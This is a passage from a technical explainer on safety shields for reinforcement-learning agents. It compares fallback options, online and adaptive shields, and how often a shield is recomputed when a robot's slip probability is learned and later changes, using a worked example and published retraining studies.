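Blocking a single action is the least disruptive response, but it works only if the program can identify the affected action and the state has another action that is at least as safe. The crossing meets both conditions, because the robot can go up instead. If the upward move became unreliable, blocking it would leave only moves that may end in the pit. The program would then also have to block the moves that lead into that cell, and possibly the earlier moves that lead to those.

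Alternatively, the program can switch to a cautious shield computed in advance. On the tilted floor, the cautious shield could be the classical one, which sends the robot through the top row. Switching takes almost no time, but the cautious shield's assumptions must still hold, and the robot must be in a state from which that shield can keep it safe. Oil makes a slide more likely but adds no new outcomes, so the classical shield remains correct. It would fail if the robot suddenly moved two cells at a time, as in the tests by Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues.

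The method's own fallback is a safety margin around the holes, which grows with the prediction error. The shield drops this margin only after the model has predicted 800 steps correctly in a row. In 60% of the trials, the robot never reached an unsafe state. However, the robot took longer to settle on a new policy because the margin blocked its old route. The method also requires knowing where the holes are.

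As a last resort, the agent can stop, if there is a safe way to. A robot on a floor can usually wait, but a flying drone can't switch off without a way to land safely. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues describe a recovery method by Lazarus and colleagues that turns off the drone's rotors and opens a parachute. Stopping also ends data collection, so waiting does not help if the model needs new observations before the software can compute a correct shield. An engineer then has to intervene or let the agent explore cautiously.

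### Preparing only for the next decision

The software can shorten the computation by considering only the states the agent may reach soon. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach for agents that decide only at certain points, such as a robot that chooses a corridor at each junction. While the robot travels along one corridor, the software computes the shield for the next junction.

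It builds a small MDP of everything that could happen before the agent arrives and during a fixed number of turns afterwards. For each corridor, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision and compares it with that of the safest corridor. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the shield allows corridors with up to twice the lowest risk. The shield therefore always allows at least one corridor.

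In two-player Snake, the researchers timed 200 computations for each setting. With a horizon of up to 17 turns, every computation took less than a second. At 20 turns, the slowest took about three seconds, and near 30 the average exceeded ten seconds. In a similar study, computing a shield in advance for every state took about six hours with a horizon of only ten.

With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent never lost a game through a collision during training. After training, it won about 96% of its games with the shield, while an agent without a shield won 54%. These results rely on a given model of the opponent's behaviour. If the software had to learn that model, it could use the latest counts for each new decision, but the model would still contain estimation errors.

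*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the later journal version, points out that the method's computing time has no upper limit. The agent may reach the junction before the shield is ready, so it needs an alternative such as waiting. The paper recommends the method only where the average time between decisions exceeds the average computing time.

### Updating a shield without resynthesis

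Some designs do most of the work before the agent starts. The shields in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, which rely on a proof made in advance, need only updated bounds during operation. One example controls a train that must stop before a fixed point. At speed v and with a guaranteed braking rate b, it needs a distance of

v² / (2b)

A train travelling at 20 metres per second with a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements later establish a braking rate of at least 0.8, the stopping distance falls to 250 metres, and the shield lets the train accelerate for longer.

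The method requires that tighter bounds only ever make the shield more permissive, so new knowledge never reclassifies a safe state as unsafe. This avoids the difficulty of making a shield stricter while the agent is moving. But the proof depends on the bounds being correct, and it no longer applies if, for example, wet rails reduce the braking rate below the established minimum.

In another version of the train example, the slope of the track is unknown. A bound measured at one place loosens with every metre the train travels, at a rate based on how quickly the slope's effect can change. This is the same idea as widening an interval as its data age.

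*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* instead adapts a prediction model at every step. Before training, neural networks learn basic movement patterns from 1,000 recorded episodes. During operation, the program represents the current dynamics, including effects such as friction and mass, as a weighted sum of these patterns. It only has to solve a small least-squares problem to update the weights.

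When the agent is near a hazard, the shield predicts the result of several candidate actions and subtracts a safety margin from each action's score. The margin comes from conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to find a range that should cover a chosen share of future errors, here 98%. The shield selects from the highest-scoring actions that remain safe after the subtraction. If no action remains safe, it takes the one with the highest score.

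The paper proves that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε allows for steps on which no candidate action passes the test. With δ = 2% and ε = 5%, the bound is 6.9%. The proof assumes that the margin is large enough with probability at least 1 − δ at every step. This is most doubtful just after a sudden change, when the margin still reflects the old errors.

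In simulations with two types of robot and four tasks, the shield ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps. The shield and a change to the training method together increased the average running time of an episode by 5% to 45%. The shield usually predicted only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors accumulate over longer horizons. It can therefore react quickly to a slippery floor but may miss a danger that the agent can avoid only by turning back much earlier.

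## The schedules compared on one worked case

The figures in this example come from a hand calculation, not an experiment. A robot works on a floor where the true probability of a slip is 0.02 on every tile. Slips are harmless on most tiles, but one tile lies on a shortcut beside a drop, and a slip there is an accident. The shield lets the robot take the shortcut once the upper bound on the slip probability is at most 0.05.

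The data come from the harmless tiles. The engineer knows that all tiles are alike, so the program pools its observations into a single count, and the shield can allow the shortcut before the robot has ever tried it. This keeps the shortcut from staying blocked just because the robot can't try it and collect data.

With Hoeffding's inequality, δ = 0.05 and the estimate at its true value, the shortcut may open when

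0.02 + √( ln(2/0.05) / (2N) ) ≤ 0.05

The square root must fall to 0.03, so N must be at least 1.844/0.0009, or about 2,050 visits. This calculation uses expected counts and makes no correction for repeated testing. A confidence sequence would raise the figure to about 4,900.

### Opening the shortcut

The table leaves out the initial shield, which the program computes before it has any data.

| Schedule | Shortcut opens at visit | Visits late | Recomputations |
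|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 visits | 3,000 | 950 | 3 |
| Doubling | 4,096 | 2,046 | 13 |
| Growth by 10% | 2,070 | 20 | 62 |
| Margin trigger | 2,050 | 0 | 1 |

With a period of 1,000 visits, the second recomputation comes slightly too early. The upper bound at visit 2,000 is 5.04%, so the shortcut stays closed until the next recomputation at visit 3,000.

The doubling rule recomputes the shield at visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At visit 2,048 the bound is 5.001%, and the next recomputation is at visit 4,096. By then the rule has recomputed the shield 13 times, the maximum that Zhang and Ji's bound allows for a single count over 4,096 steps.

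If 10% growth in the visit count triggers a recomputation, the shortcut can open at most about 10% late, or by visit 2,255 here. If every step were exactly 10%, growing the count from 1 to 2,050 would take ln 2,050 / ln 1.1 = 80 recomputations. The actual number is 62 because counts are whole numbers, which makes the early steps larger than 10%.

The margin trigger needs only one recomputation because a single probability decides whether the shield changes.

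The 10% rule opens the shortcut 930 visits earlier than the fixed period but needs 59 more recomputations. That is worthwhile only if avoiding the detour for about 16 visits saves more than one recomputation uses. The doubling rule opens the shortcut later than the fixed period here and needs more recomputations to do so, but it recomputes less often in a long run. By visit 100,000 it has recomputed the shield 17 times, compared with 100 for the fixed period.

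The order in the table depends a lot on luck, because 2,050 is just above a power of two. With a risk limit of 5.01% instead of 5%, the doubling rule would open the shortcut at visit 2,048, well before the fixed period does. Chance in the data has the same effect. In a little under half of all runs, the robot slips at most 40 times in its first 2,048 visits, and the doubling rule opens the shortcut at visit 2,048. The fixed period opens it at visit 2,000 in a little under half of runs. Averaged over many runs, the shortcut opens at roughly visit 2,500 with the fixed period and 3,100 with doubling, so the average difference is smaller than in the table.

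The type of interval matters as much as the schedule. Hoeffding's inequality gives especially loose intervals for small probabilities. A Clopper–Pearson interval at the same confidence level would reach the limit after just over 200 visits, so the doubling rule would open the shortcut at visit 256 and the fixed period would open it at visit 1,000. The linearly updating intervals that Brorholt and colleagues use by default would reach the limit after about 320 visits.

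### Closing it again

At visit 10,000 the floor becomes more slippery, and the slip probability jumps to 0.10. The shortcut is now twice as dangerous as the limit allows. If the program averages over all its data, its estimate n visits after the change is

(200 + 0.10n) / (10,000 + n)

because the first 10,000 visits contributed 200 slips. At visit 12,000 the estimate is 400/12,000 = 3.3%. Adding the half-width of 1.2 percentage points gives an upper bound of 4.6%, so the shortcut stays open. At visit 13,000 the estimate is 500/13,000 = 3.8% and the bound is 5.04%, so the 1,000-visit schedule finally closes it.

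Recomputing the shield after every visit would hardly help, because the bound doesn't pass 5% until visit 12,914, which is also when the margin trigger fires. The fixed-period schedule takes 3,000 visits to react. The estimator causes 2,914 visits of that delay, and the schedule causes the other 86.

The doubling rule recomputes the shield at visit 8,192 and not again until visit 16,384, when it closes the shortcut. Here the schedule causes more than half of the delay. The 10% rule recomputes at visit 12,680, just before the data are sufficient, and closes the shortcut at its next recomputation, at visit 13,948.

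Suppose the robot crosses the shortcut once for every ten visits to harmless tiles. After the change, it has about one accident per 100 visits. It has 29 accidents before the shortcut is closed under the margin trigger, 30 under the fixed period, 39 under the 10% rule and 64 under doubling.

### An estimator that forgets

A test on recent data detects the change much earlier. By visit 10,000, the interval for the slip probability runs from 0.6% to 3.4%. The program computes a second interval from only the latest 500 visits, with a half-width of 6.1 percentage points. After about 465 visits on the slippery floor, this window contains 47 slips, or 9.4%, and its lower bound rises above 3.4%, so the two intervals no longer overlap. An exact binomial test at the same level needs only 26 slips in the window, which takes about 200 visits on the slippery floor.

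Whatever the schedule, the early warning is useful only if the program recomputes the shield from recent visits. If it uses all 10,465 visits, the estimate is 2.4% and the upper bound 3.7%, so the new shield leaves the shortcut open. If it uses only the latest 500, the upper bound is 15.5% and the new shield closes the shortcut.

The test also needs an up-to-date interval to compare with. A program that relies on the margin trigger alone last recomputed its shield at visit 2,050, when the upper bound was 5%. The slip rate in the window would have to exceed 11.1% to contradict that bound, and the new true rate is 10%. The program should therefore keep updating the interval even when the shield doesn't need to change.

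Always using the latest 500 visits would not work either, because with a true slip probability of 0.02, the upper bound would stay at about 8.1% and the shortcut would never open. Using the latest 3,000 visits is a reasonable compromise on this floor. The upper bound settles at 4.5%, low enough to open the shortcut, and passes 5% about 200 visits after the change. The 1,000-visit schedule then closes the shortcut at visit 11,000 instead of 13,000, which cuts the number of accidents from 30 to about 10. However, an unlucky run of slips closes a safe shortcut at roughly 2% of recomputations.

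If the doubling rule counts all visits, its next recomputation still comes at visit 16,384, however quickly the estimate forgets old data.

Suilen and colleagues tested limited memory on learning policies, not shields. Their agent had to reach the end of a chain of 30 states. One action moved it forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sent it back to the start, while another had these probabilities reversed. After between 100 and 100,000 runs, the researchers swapped the probabilities, so the agent had to switch actions. The program started a new round of learning whenever a count doubled, and it capped the weight of earlier data. Only linearly updating intervals found the best policy both before and after the swap, and they adapted faster with a lower cap. Point estimates and UCRL2 failed to recover even with a cap.

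### A computing delay of 300 visits

Suppose each recomputation lasts 300 visits, the robot keeps working meanwhile, and the program merges any waiting requests into one. In the table, the estimator averages over all data except in the last row, where the program recomputes from the latest 500 visits.

| Schedule | Opens without delay | Opens with delay | Closes without delay | Closes with delay |
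|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 visits | 3,000 | 3,300 | 13,000 | 13,300 |
| Doubling | 4,096 | 4,396 | 16,384 | 16,684 |
| Growth by 10% | 2,070 | 2,401 | 13,948 | 14,111 |
| Margin trigger | 2,050 | 2,350 | 12,914 | 13,214 |
| Test on the latest 500 visits | – | – | 10,465 | 10,765 |

Most results move by 300 visits. The 10% rule changes more, because up to about visit 3,000 the count grows by 10% before the program can finish computing a shield. Until then, the rule behaves like a fixed period of 300 visits, and it opens the shortcut after eight recomputations instead of 62.

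The doubling figures assume that the thresholds stay at powers of two. If the program instead waits until the count has doubled since it last copied the data, the early backlog shifts the sequence to visits 301, 602, 1,204 and 2,408. The shortcut opens at visit 2,708, much earlier than with powers of two, but after the change it stays open until visit 19,564.

The delay matters most for the test on recent data, where it increases the reaction time from 465 visits to 765 unless the program blocks the shortcut as soon as the test fires.

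### Published comparisons of cost and benefit

Researchers have compared update schedules more thoroughly for prediction models, such as programs that detect fraud or forecast flight delays. These models also go out of date and take time and money to retrain.

The closest match to the floor example is *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), which reports 3,933 runs with limited numbers of retrainings and explicit delays. In the main artificial test, the rule linking the data to the correct answers changed halfway through a stream of 10,000 items. The program could retrain its model 5, 10 or 20 times. One schedule retrained at fixed intervals, another retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third used ADWIN, a statistical test that compares older with newer errors. The table gives the accuracy after the change for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

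| Type of change | Fixed intervals | Error threshold | ADWIN | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Back and forth | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

Fixed intervals performed clearly better than the other schedules under sudden and gradual changes, and their deficit in the last row may be due to chance. The error threshold did badly because random noise used up 66–77% of its retrainings before the change. ADWIN mostly failed to detect gradual change.

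Differences in setup may explain why this seems to contradict the floor example, where the trigger on recent data reacts fastest. The floor calculation uses expected counts, so it contains no false alarms, and it does not limit the number of recomputations. Each retraining in Dasari's tests also used only recent data, which removes most of the delay that the fixed period causes on the floor.

When the delay for retraining and installing a model was 520 steps and the interval was 500, the program skipped every other update, or about half of the 20 planned retrainings. After a sudden change, a longer delay improved the error-threshold schedule from 49.3% to 71.7% because, like a minimum gap, it kept the program from wasting its retrainings so quickly.

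In further tests, where the model also made a small correction after every item, none of the schedules beat never retraining by a meaningful margin. The nearest equivalent for a shield would be to update single actions as data arrive, as the margin trigger allows. But Dasari's result is for a simple linear model and does not show that this would work as well for a shield.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, defined a single cost that combines the errors caused by an old model with the expense of training a new one. They tuned three schedules on past data and compared them with the best schedule in hindsight. Retraining when the estimated cost of the old model passed a threshold came closest to that optimum in six of nine tests. On electricity price data, its total cost was 8% above the optimum, compared with 64% for a tuned fixed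 interval, 17% for never retraining and 286% for ADWIN. On flight delays, the fixed interval did slightly better, at 5% above the optimum compared with 6% for the threshold. The comparison somewhat favours the threshold, because they scored the schedules with the same estimate of staleness that the threshold uses.

The error threshold probably benefited from past data from the same source. Dasari set it from a few calibration runs, and its behavior varied widely between random streams. An engineer without a representative training run to tune on may therefore be safer with a fixed period.

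The best schedule can depend heavily on how much an update counts against prediction errors. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn et al., 2025) expresses this weight as a ratio α, where α = 0.1 treats one retraining as equal to getting 10% of a period's predictions wrong. On electricity prices, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times on average at α = 0.1 and never at α = 0.9. ADWIN retrained once on average in both cases because it doesn't take α into account. A method that forecast the errors of present and future models came closer to the optimum than ADWIN at both values of α.

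Regol and colleagues also give a quick check on whether retraining can pay at all. If the error rates of models trained one period apart never differ by more than L, the best schedule over T periods includes at most

T − √(α/L)

retrainings. With T = 10, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, the limit is 0.5, so the engineer should keep the old model. For a shield, the errors would include accidents, which are harder to express in the same units as the price of an update.

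### The schedules side by side

On this floor, the best combination is a margin trigger to open the shortcut and a test on recent data to close it. Together they need two recomputations, one at visit 2,050 and one at about visit 10,465. In the table, the longest delay while learning is the worst case over all possible values of the required number of visits. The delay after the change comes from the example and excludes computing time.

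| Schedule | Recomputations to open the shortcut | Longest delay while learning | Delay after the change | What must be tuned | Evidence on real shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 visits | 3 | just under 1,000 visits | 3,000 visits | the period | Brorholt and colleagues compared five periods in simulated environments that never changed |
| Doubling | 13 | almost 100% of the visits needed | 6,384 visits | nothing | none; Suilen and colleagues used it for robust policies |
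| Growth by 10% | 62 | about 10% of the visits needed | 3,948 visits | the growth factor | none; Boone and Gaujal studied a shrinking growth factor for policies |
| Margin trigger | 1 | none | 2,914 visits | nothing in this example | none |
| Test on the latest 500 visits, then recomputing from them | does not open it | needs another schedule | about 465 visits | window length and false-alarm rate | Georgescu and colleagues tested a related trigger, without statistics, in two simulated tasks |
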